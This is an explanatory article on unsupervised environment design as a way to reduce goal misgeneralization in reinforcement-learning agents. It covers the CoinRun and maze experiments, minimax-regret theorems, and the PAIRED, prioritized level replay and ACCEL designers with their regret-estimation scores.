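# Unsupervised environment design as a safety technique: whether designed training levels can reduce goal misgeneralization

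## Goal misgeneralization and the automatic design of training levels

In unsupervised environment design (UED), an algorithm called the level designer chooses or builds the situations in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced UED to produce agents that learn complex skills and keep them in unfamiliar surroundings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) later proposed it as a defense against goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent in a new situation stays skilled but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

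### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

A simulated mouse in a maze on a small grid can move up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese. Its return is the total reward it collects, with a reward on step *t* multiplied by γ^(*t*−1). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so the mouse gets a higher return for reaching the cheese sooner. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that reaches the cheese in five steps gets a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while one that takes twenty steps gets about 0.14.

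A level is one maze with its walls, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's position all specified. The level space is the set of all levels the simulator can produce. The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to increase its average return over them.

Suppose that this distribution puts the cheese in the top-left corner in nearly every level. "Go to the cheese" is the developers' true goal. "Go to the top-left corner" is a proxy goal that leads to the same behavior in almost all of training. Only a level with the cheese somewhere else can separate the two. This is a distinguishing level, one where a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can earn less than the best possible return under the true goal. If one training level in a thousand is a distinguishing level, a mouse that always heads for the corner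 loses at most 0.001 of average return. This gives training only a weak incentive to favor the true goal, and training may well stop before that incentive has any effect.

### The CoinRun demonstration

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, an arcade-style game with algorithmically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

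Several proxy goals would fit this behavior, including "run right" and "run to the end wall". To tell them apart, the team made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic, a second network that estimates future return and steers the policy's updates during training, had learned a different proxy. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

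The mouse example is based on a maze experiment in the same work. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers also tried varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner, which made the corner an imperfect guide. The agent still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

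### A wrong goal is different from a lack of skill

Most failures of agents in new situations are plain incompetence, but in goal misgeneralization an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both kinds of failure in a single agent. Its task was to visit colored spheres in a 3D world in an order that it did not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received.

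An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the anti-expert scored far below zero. The distinction matters for safety because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an incompetent agent causes only accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Making an agent more capable may therefore not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of what is rewarding. Improving the world model reduces clumsy mistakes, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

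Here, "goal" describes behavior and implies nothing about desires. Shah and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behavior there fits a different task. An agent that could not do the intended task has a capability problem.

Recent evidence supports describing trained agents as having goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects such as a red cross in mazes, then tested each agent in mazes with pairs of objects it had not encountered together. Training did not require consistent choices between these objects, but a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

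### Why a correct reward does not prevent it

The reward in CoinRun was correct. In every level, it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to underspecified feedback, because several goals fit the training data and the data do not determine which one the agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that cannot be distinguished by behavior in training but lead to different behavior outside it.

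Goal misgeneralization differs from the better-known problem of specification gaming. In specification gaming, the reward is flawed and the agent earns a high score by doing something undesirable, whereas a misgeneralizing agent earns a low score on a correct reward. The two can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, because developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalize badly from it.

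An agent can also learn the wrong goal when training is only partly ambiguous. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around during that time, so collecting shields was a good policy. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shields had never earned any reward and the agent had eaten apples in training, so it had the information needed to distinguish the two goals, but confusing them barely reduced its training reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

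Which of the possible goals an agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent reward. Brown and Young found that shape generally guided their agents more than color did, and that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target.

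More varied training is the obvious remedy, and a little variety can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. But this fix requires developers to know in advance what needs to vary, in this case the coin's position, and Shah and colleagues regard that as the core difficulty. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurants for its user instead of arranging meetings where the user prefers them. Training without a pandemic cannot correct this, and few developers in 2019 would have thought to include one.

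### Three ways to fill in what the developer leaves open

Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that listing every edge case that matters in a real application may be impossible, and that even a developer who knew them all would need a great deal of time to turn them into a training distribution. They propose that developers supply only an underspecified environment, meaning a simulator with free parameters. For a warehouse robot, the parameters might be the positions of objects in a bin, and for the mouse they are the positions of the walls, the starting square and the cheese. Setting every parameter yields a level. UED is the task of using the simulator and the agent's current policy to produce a distribution of levels for further training. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. Jiang (2023) explains in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that most earlier methods for automatically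 ordering training tasks assumed a known set of target tasks, while UED needs only the level space.

The simplest designer sets the parameters at random, so domain randomization is a form of UED, though it does not adapt levels to the agent. Random levels rarely contain useful structure. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, describe an agent that trained on randomly scattered obstacles and then could not find its way through a plain four-room layout, because it had seldom practiced walking around walls.

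Another option is a designer that picks levels that minimize the agent's return. This targets the agent's weaknesses, but the surest way to lower the return in a maze is to wall off the goal. The agent then gets no reward, whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

The option that Dennis and colleagues favor is a designer that maximizes regret. The regret of a policy in a level is the best return possible in that level minus the return that the policy earns there. Take the mouse that always runs to the top-left corner and stays there, again with γ = 0.9, in two levels:

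| Level | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner, five steps away | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Cheese three steps away, off the route to the corner | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

A regret-maximizing designer picks the level with the cheese off the route, and that level exposes the proxy goal. The mouse's return is also 0 in a maze where walls seal off the cheese, so a return-minimizing designer ranks the two mazes equally. But the best possible return in the sealed maze is 0 too, so its regret is 0 and a regret-maximizing designer does not pick it.

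Regret also tends to be higher when the agent fails an easy level than when it fails a hard one. If the mouse fails to reach the cheese, its regret is 0.81 when the cheese is three steps away but only 0.14 when it is twenty steps away. Jaques and Dennis point out that the designer therefore searches for the easiest levels that the agent still fails. As the agent masters those, the designer has to move on to harder ones, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to rank levels by difficulty.

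The agent trains to reduce its regret in the levels it receives. If both sides succeed fully, the agent ends up with a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret over the whole level space is as small as possible. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for making decisions when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes.

### From robust skill to the right goal

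For its first few years, UED was a method for improving agents' skill. In Dennis and colleagues' tests on hand-designed mazes, agents trained by regret solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, while agents trained by domain randomization never solved either. Follow-up work also promoted UED for faster learning and robustness. The safety idea appeared only in the original paper's closing remarks on broader impact, where Dennis and colleagues hoped that automatic level design might catch troublesome cases before they appear in deployment.

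Abdel Sadek, Michael Dennis and colleagues turned that hope into a specific proposal. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, moving the cheese out of the corner creates regret. A regret-maximizing designer will therefore keep supplying such levels until the mouse's behavior changes, and nobody has to know beforehand that the corner is the proxy. The team supports the proposal with theorems and grid-world experiments. In the experiments, current regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than domain randomization but did not always prevent it.

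The team states that the proposal rests on two assumptions. First, the reward must be reliable in levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, which are often unusual cases that the developers may not have considered when they wrote the reward. Second, the agent must be able to train in those levels once the designer has identified them. If every maze available before deployment has its cheese in the corner, the designer will find no regret from an agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese.

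## Why minimizing worst-case regret rules out the proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their proposal on two theorems. Ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal even though its average return is nearly optimal (Theorem 1). A policy that comes close to minimax regret cannot fail this way on any mix of levels from the level space (Theorem 2).

Both theorems concern a simplified setting with a finite number of levels, an agent that can see everything about the level it is in, and returns from 0 to 1. "Return" here means expected return, averaged over any chance events in the level and any random choices the policy makes.

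### Levels that can tell two goals apart

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level does not penalize the agent for pursuing the proxy goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return under the true goal by more than a threshold C.

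For the mouse, mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing. A maze where walls seal off the cheese is an exception, because every policy earns 0 under the true goal and so none does worse than another. If walls seal off the corner instead, the level is distinguishing, because every policy is equally good for the proxy goal, including one that never touches the cheese.

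Even on a distinguishing level, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can still earn true return. Suppose the proxy goal gives credit only for the first visit to the corner. One mouse goes to the corner and stays there, while another goes to the corner and then walks on to the cheese. Both are optimal for the proxy goal, but only the mouse that stays earns no true return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the shift from training to deployment by the share of levels that are C-distinguishing, which rises from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

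### How near-optimal training can end in the proxy goal

Theorem 1 covers the standard objective of maximizing average return over a fixed training distribution. Real training seldom reaches the exact optimum, so the theorem is about the set of policies whose average training return is within a small number ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and its true return there is more than β × C below the best.

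The proof constructs such a policy. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy follows any proxy-optimal behavior. In C-distinguishing levels, it follows a proxy-optimal behavior that loses more than C, which exists by definition. During training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because proxy-optimal behavior is also optimal for the true goal there. In the remaining share α of levels, it loses at most 1, the full range of returns. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is at most ε, so the policy is near-optimal. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than β × C.

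Shah and colleagues had already traced goal misgeneralization to training data that fit several goals. Theorem 1 adds a condition under which at least one near-optimal policy is certain to have the wrong goal.

As an example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and β = 0.95. Suppose that the mouse can reach the cheese in every level, and that it earns 1 for doing so and 0 otherwise. Three possible policies then compare as follows:

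| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Largest regret in any level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the corner and stays there | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, but fails in 2% of attempts in every level | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three policies are within 0.02 of the best training return, so training to this precision could end with any of them. The corner-seeking mouse has a higher average training return than the slightly clumsy one, which earns almost twenty times as much in deployment. Ranking by largest regret instead puts the clumsy mouse above the corner-seeking one.

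Closer optimization would also exclude the corner-seeking mouse, but only once ε is smaller than α. If one training level in 100,000 is distinguishing, training has to get within 0.00001 of the best average return. If no level is distinguishing, even perfect optimization can't exclude the mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw something similar when they trained for longer in mazes with both cheese and a dish, where the proxy goal was to reach the dish. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

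### Why a small worst-case regret excludes it

For any α and β, if a policy's largest regret over the level space is within ε of the smallest achievable, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best (Theorem 2).

The proof is short:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can behave optimally in all of them. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
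2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. The deployment levels come from the same level space, so the policy's average regret in deployment is an average of numbers no larger than ε.
4. Because one policy can be optimal in every level at once, this average regret equals the gap between the policy's average return and the best achievable average return. That gap is therefore at most ε as well.

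In the example, the corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret of 1, so minimizing worst-case regret rules it out. Every remaining policy earns at least 0.98 in deployment.

The proxy goal plays no part in this argument, so the guarantee covers all proxy goals at once, and plain incompetence too.

The theorems differ partly because they assume different degrees of success in training. An ε of 0.02 in average return allows complete failure in 2% of the training levels, whereas the same ε in worst-case regret allows it in none. Any policy that meets the worst-case standard also meets the average standard, whatever the training distribution, so the worst-case standard is at least as hard to reach. Theorem 2 describes the policies that training produces if it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

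Discounting affects how small ε has to be. With γ = 0.9, cheese forty steps away is worth 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, so a mouse could ignore it and still keep its regret below 0.02. The grid-world experiments used γ = 0.999 and episodes of at most 128 steps, so any cheese within reach was worth at least 0.88, and ignoring it always produced a large regret.

Low worst-case regret is also necessary for protection this broad. Suppose a policy is within ε of optimal under every possible distribution of levels. For any given level, one of those distributions produces only that level, so the policy's regret there is at most ε. Its worst-case regret is therefore at most ε too. Developers who want robustness to every possible shift need such a policy, whichever training method they use. Developers who can predict the shift need less, because they can train directly on the levels they expect.

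### When the level designer falls short

Theorem 2 assumes that the level designer always finds the levels with the most regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. One version treats training as a game in which the agent and the designer choose at the same time. Training ends when the agent could lower its regret by at most ε and the designer could raise it by at most δ. In the other, the designer responds to each policy with levels whose average regret is within δ of the maximum. Either way, the agent's return in deployment is within ε + δ of the best possible return.

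A slightly imperfect designer loosens the bound only slightly. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the agent still comes within 0.07 of the best return. But δ can be large if the designer misses a whole category of levels. If it never moves the cheese out of the corner, the regret it finds for the corner-seeking mouse is 1 below the maximum, so δ = 1 and the bound permits any return.

### Why a designer should not simply minimize return

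Worst-case regret is easy to confuse with worst-case return. Dennis and colleagues connect the main ways of choosing levels to classical rules for deciding under ignorance. Drawing levels uniformly at random corresponds to Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Choosing the levels where the agent earns least corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case outcome. Choosing the levels with the most regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret.

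Maximin can distinguish a cheese-seeking mouse from a corner-seeking one, which earns 0 whenever it ignores the cheese, but only if the cheese is reachable in every maze. If even one maze has the cheese sealed off, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and maximin gives no reason to prefer the cheese-seeking mouse to the corner-seeking one, or to a mouse that never moves.

Theorem 4 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this example. Let *v* be the best return that any policy can earn in the levels that a return-minimizing designer picks. In all other levels, a maximin-optimal policy only has to earn at least *v*. Some maximin-optimal policy therefore earns, in each of those levels, the lowest achievable return that is at least *v*. If *v* is 0, such a policy can earn nothing in levels where success is easy.

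The team also tested maximin by training agents with designers that scored levels by how little the agent earned. In most runs in the mouse-and-corner mazes, about 80% of the levels these designers stored for training were unsolvable, compared with only about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. When distinguishing levels were more common, the unsolvable share fell to about half, but only about 7% of randomly generated mazes are unsolvable when the cheese can be anywhere. The resulting agents did badly even in non-distinguishing levels, so they lacked skill as well as the right goal. The researchers suspect that the agents seldom received any reward.

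Minimax regret avoids this trap. Dennis and colleagues proved a related result for tasks where outcomes are clearly successes or failures, and the difference in reward between the two is larger than the variation within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does so. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states this guarantee for training. If the agent and the designer reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level, under suitable conditions on the reward.

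### How likely the proxy goal is

Theorem 1 proves only that a near-optimal policy can pursue the proxy goal. It doesn't give the probability that training will find such a policy rather than one that pursues the true goal. That probability depends on the learning process's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose not to model.

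The format of an agent's input can strongly affect which goal it learns. In one of the researchers' experiments, which used the mazes with cheese and a dish, the input was a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. When one grid marked the cheese and one marked the dish, all training methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. The researchers then added redundant copies of the dish grid without changing the rewards or the levels. This made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, while regret-based methods performed about as well as before.

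An agent's preferences also depend on its training history. Brown and Young found that preferences learned in a first stage of training can block new ones in a second. If the targets of the two stages shared a feature, such as their color, the agents came to value the second target's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. Reversing the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Theorem 1 doesn't account for these effects, because it considers only the returns of finished policies.

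Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of the tendency itself. They analyze an idealized learner that trades regret against complexity. For each candidate policy, they calculate a score that is roughly

*n* × regret + λ × log *n*

where *n* is the number of episodes seen so far, regret is the policy's average regret in the training levels, and λ measures the complexity of the policy as the network represents it. The learner favors the policy with the lowest score. As *n* grows, the regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with more regret can win at first and lose later. The switch comes when *n* / log *n* equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

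Suppose seeking the cheese is 200 units of λ more complex than seeking the corner, and the corner-seeking mouse earns nothing in distinguishing levels. If distinguishing levels make up 10% of training, the difference in average regret is about 0.1 and the switch comes after roughly 20,000 episodes. If they make up 1%, the switch comes after roughly 250,000 episodes. On this theory, a designer that makes distinguishing levels more common should make the switch happen earlier, although Elliott and colleagues did not test any level designers.

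They trained agents in a version of the mouse's maze with no interior walls. In one typical run, the cheese was at a random position in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. At first, the agent moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way, and eventually it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 such runs, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 in the earliest stage to 126 in the middle one and 329 in the last. Stopping training in the middle stage would have produced an agent that sought the corner.

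This is good evidence that a proxy goal can be a natural stage in learning the true one, but weaker evidence about when real agents switch to the true goal. The link between the idealized learner and gradient-based training remains unproven. Also, in all the runs whose timing the team compared, the cheese was at a random position in at least 40% of episodes, while Theorem 1 is meant for cases with far fewer distinguishing levels.

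### Close to the best can still be catastrophic

The theorems compare a policy with the best possible one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that such comparisons cannot distinguish mediocre outcomes from catastrophic ones, citing Abdel Sadek and colleagues' use of regret as an example. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want.

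Their main illustration is the building game Minecraft. People have spent a long time building a city there, and they are considering whether to bring in an AI agent to help. The baseline value is what they get by carrying on alone. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a world of randomly chosen blocks, or of nothing but air. Falling from the baseline to the orthogonal value means losing everything they have built. A return is "η-catastrophic" if it is at or below

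η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

so η = 1 stands for the loss of the whole difference, and smaller values for the loss of a part of it.

By this standard, the corner-seeking mouse is harmless. It has the largest possible regret when the cheese is somewhere other than the corner, but its return of 0 is what the developers would have had without a mouse.

A policy can also be catastrophic even when its regret is small. Suppose returns run from 0, for the most damage a malicious agent could do, to 1, for the best achievable outcome. On such a wide scale, the baseline value might be 0.995 and the orthogonal value 0.98. A policy that earns 0.98 then satisfies Theorem 2 with ε = 0.02 but is still fully catastrophic.

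Theorem 2 can still give some protection against catastrophe if developers know more about the scale. If the best policy is at least as good as having no agent, a policy within ε of the best can fall at most ε below that baseline. For example, if the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value by 0.5, an ε of 0.02 limits the loss to 4% of that difference. The theorem does not provide the difference, which may be hard to estimate in a complex environment.

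### What the guarantee needs

Even if training gets close to minimax regret, Theorem 2 protects a deployed agent only under five conditions.

1. The level space contains the relevant levels. The proof covers only situations that the simulator can produce. If a tenth of what the agent meets in deployment lies outside the level space, it could fail completely there, and the guaranteed return in the mouse example falls from 0.98 to about 0.88.
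2. The level designer can find those levels. A level that the simulator could produce but the designer never reaches has no effect on training.
3. The designer can estimate regret. This requires an estimate of the best possible return, which is usually unknown. If every regret estimate is off by at most *e*, the level with the highest estimate has a true regret within 2*e* of the maximum, so errors of this kind add up to 2*e* to the bound.
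4. The reward is correct in those levels. If it is wrong, the theorem still holds, but what it then guarantees is near-optimal pursuit of the wrong goal.
5. The agent can observe what matters. The proof relies on a single policy that is optimal in every level, and there may be no such policy if two levels look the same but call for different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only a weaker bound for this case, and Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning can stall once the designer supplies only levels whose regret the agent cannot reduce.

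## How the level designer finds and scores levels

To find the levels where the agent's regret is highest, a level designer needs candidate levels and a way to score them. Most work on UED builds on one of three designs. PAIRED trains a network to construct levels, prioritized level replay draws levels at random and replays the most useful ones, and ACCEL also edits the levels it keeps.

### PAIRED: a generator rewarded by the gap between two agents

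Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) along with UED itself. It trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want, the antagonist is a second agent learning the same task, and the adversary is the level designer. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level by setting the simulator's free parameters. In a maze, it places blocks one at a time on an empty grid, then the agent, then the goal.
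2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the level.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to widen this gap, and the protagonist to narrow it.

The gap approximates regret, using the antagonist's best return in place of the best possible return. If walls seal off the cheese, both mice earn 0 and so does the adversary. To earn more, the adversary has to build a level that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot yet solve reliably.

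A weak antagonist makes the gap smaller than the protagonist's actual regret. If both mice run to the corner and ignore the cheese, the gap is 0 even though the protagonist's regret is as high as it can be.

PAIRED needs a simulator that lets the adversary set every parameter that matters. The adversary can then, in principle, produce any level in the level space, including kinds that random sampling would practically never produce. But it is hard to train because its only reward comes after it has placed the last piece, which gives little indication of which placements made the level useful. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls the difficulty of training the designer the Achilles heel of methods like PAIRED.

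*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found a different problem in CarRacing, a driving game where the adversary lays out a closed track by choosing up to 12 control points. PAIRED's adversary came to favor tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Training on them taught the protagonist to drive in ways that failed even on simple tracks, and the adversary's tracks became simpler over time.

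### Prioritized level replay: sampling and keeping

A level designer can select levels instead of building them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method in which the simulator generates levels at random and the designer only chooses which ones the agent plays again. Selecting levels requires much less of the simulator than building them. The levels must share the same underlying rules, and the simulator must be able to reload each level from an identifier. Any game that generates its levels from random seeds meets these requirements, because the seed identifies the level.

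Before each episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. For replays, it combines two considerations, how high the level's score is and how long ago the agent last played it:

replay probability = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

score share of level *i* = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) ÷ Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

staleness share of level *i* = (*c* − *C*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (*c* − *C*ⱼ)

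The level with the highest score has rank 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the algorithm favors top-ranked levels, with small values favoring them more. The counter *c* is the number of episodes so far, *C*ᵢ is its value when the agent last played level *i*, and ρ sets the weight of staleness. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, three stored levels might compare as follows:

| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Score share | Staleness share | Replay probability |
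| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The third level has the lowest score, but the agent replays it more often than the second because its score is older. Staleness matters because each score reflects the agent's policy when it last played the level, and that policy has since changed.

### Why the robust version trains on less data

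The original algorithm updates the policy after every episode, including those in new random levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that this weakens the minimax regret guarantee. Their variant, robust prioritized level replay, works like this:

1. Decide at random whether to sample a new level or replay one from a buffer of fixed size.
2. In a new level, let the agent play an episode but leave its policy unchanged.
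3. In a replayed level, let the agent play an episode and update its policy.
4. Score the level either way, and keep it in the buffer if its score is high enough, discarding the lowest-scoring level when the buffer is full.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share *q* of training comes from uncurated random levels. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2*q* of the smallest achievable. With *q* = 0.5 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. With *q* = 0.1 it is 0.2, and with *q* = 0 the agent has a minimax regret policy. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight up to a constant factor in some environments. Uncurated levels do harm because they reward the agent for doing well in typical random levels, even at the expense of robustness.

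In the maze experiments, agents trained with the robust version solved significantly more test mazes than agents trained with the original version or with domain randomization, after the same number of policy updates. Both forms of level replay outperformed PAIRED well before 250 million steps, even when PAIRED trained for 3 billion. In CarRacing, agents trained with the robust version drove significantly better than those trained with the original on 20 tracks modeled on Formula One circuits, despite half as many policy updates.

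The team also combined the two approaches, using PAIRED's adversary to generate levels and giving each agent its own replay buffer. The combination did much better than PAIRED in CarRacing but still worse than domain randomization. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* notes that the guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, which the theory does not ensure, and that replay depends entirely on the levels the generator produces.

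### ACCEL: editing levels that the agent has played

Random sampling is less likely to find useful levels as levels get larger, because the number of possible mazes grows exponentially with the number of squares. Even when prioritized level replay finds a useful maze, it cannot modify that maze to make new ones.

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, adds an editing step to robust level replay. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without updating its policy, and the level enters the buffer only if it scores highly. In the maze experiments, the process started from empty rooms and edited levels that the agent could already solve with low estimated regret, to make them challenging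 again.

Editing requires a simulator that can change individual elements of a stored level. It also relies on the assumption that regret varies smoothly, so that a small change to a high-regret level usually yields another high-regret level. The assumption held well enough in mazes. On generated 51-by-51 mazes, much larger than any in training, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 53% of attempts and agents trained with robust level replay in 25%, while every other method failed.

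The designs therefore differ in what they can find:

| Design | Source of new levels | What the simulator must allow | Can it find a kind of level that random sampling never produces? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIRED | A trained generator | Setting every relevant parameter | Yes, if training leads the generator there |
| Robust level replay | Random sampling | Sampling levels and reloading them | No |
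| ACCEL | Random sampling and small edits | Sampling, reloading and editing levels | Yes, if a series of edits leads there and the levels on the way score highly enough to stay in the buffer |

Suppose the random generator always puts the cheese in the corner, although the simulator allows it anywhere. Robust level replay will never find a level that distinguishes going to the cheese from going to the corner, however good its scores are. PAIRED's adversary can place the cheese elsewhere, and ACCEL can move it with a single edit. None of the three methods can help if the simulator has no parameter for the cheese's position.

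The choice of edits matters too. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) organizes levels into a graph whose edges lead from easier levels to harder ones, for example by adding an obstacle. Its algorithm, PATH, moves along an edge only once the agent's average return in the current level reaches a threshold, and abandons a path if the agent stays below the threshold for too long. It first explores many paths at random and later concentrates on regions with high estimated regret. This makes good use of an ordering by difficulty, but a level that exposes a proxy goal may be no harder than the ones before it, and a graph whose edges only add walls would never produce a level with the cheese in a new place.

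### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

In a small maze, a program can calculate the shortest path to the cheese, which gives the best possible return and therefore the exact regret. Few other tasks allow this. Finding the best return in a level generally requires solving the level, and a designer that could solve every level would have little need to train an agent.

Most designers therefore rely on the critic's predictions of future return. Let V(sₜ) be the prediction at step *t*. After each step, the algorithm calculates a prediction error

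δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is positive if the step went better than predicted. The advantage estimate Aₜ adds up the errors from step *t* to the end of the episode, multiplying the error at step *k* by (γλ)^(*k*−*t*), where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When γ and λ are both 1, Aₜ is the return the agent actually earned from step *t* onward minus the return the critic predicted. Four scores are in common use:

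| Score | Formula | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIRED gap | antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return | A second agent |
| Positive value loss | (1/*T*) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0) | A critic |
| Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) | (1/*T*) Σₜ (Rₘₐₓ − V(sₜ)) | A critic and a record of the agent's best return in the level so far, Rₘₐₓ |
| Learnability | *p*(1 − *p*) | A success rate *p*, measured over several episodes |

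*T* is the length of the episode. The original version of prioritized level replay used another score, the average absolute value of Aₜ. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced it because it does not generally correspond to regret and can favor policies with highly variable results. They acknowledge that positive value loss, which counts only the steps from which the agent did better than predicted, is heavily biased because it measures the agent against its own current policy. MaxMC reduces this bias by using the highest return the agent has earned on the level so far.

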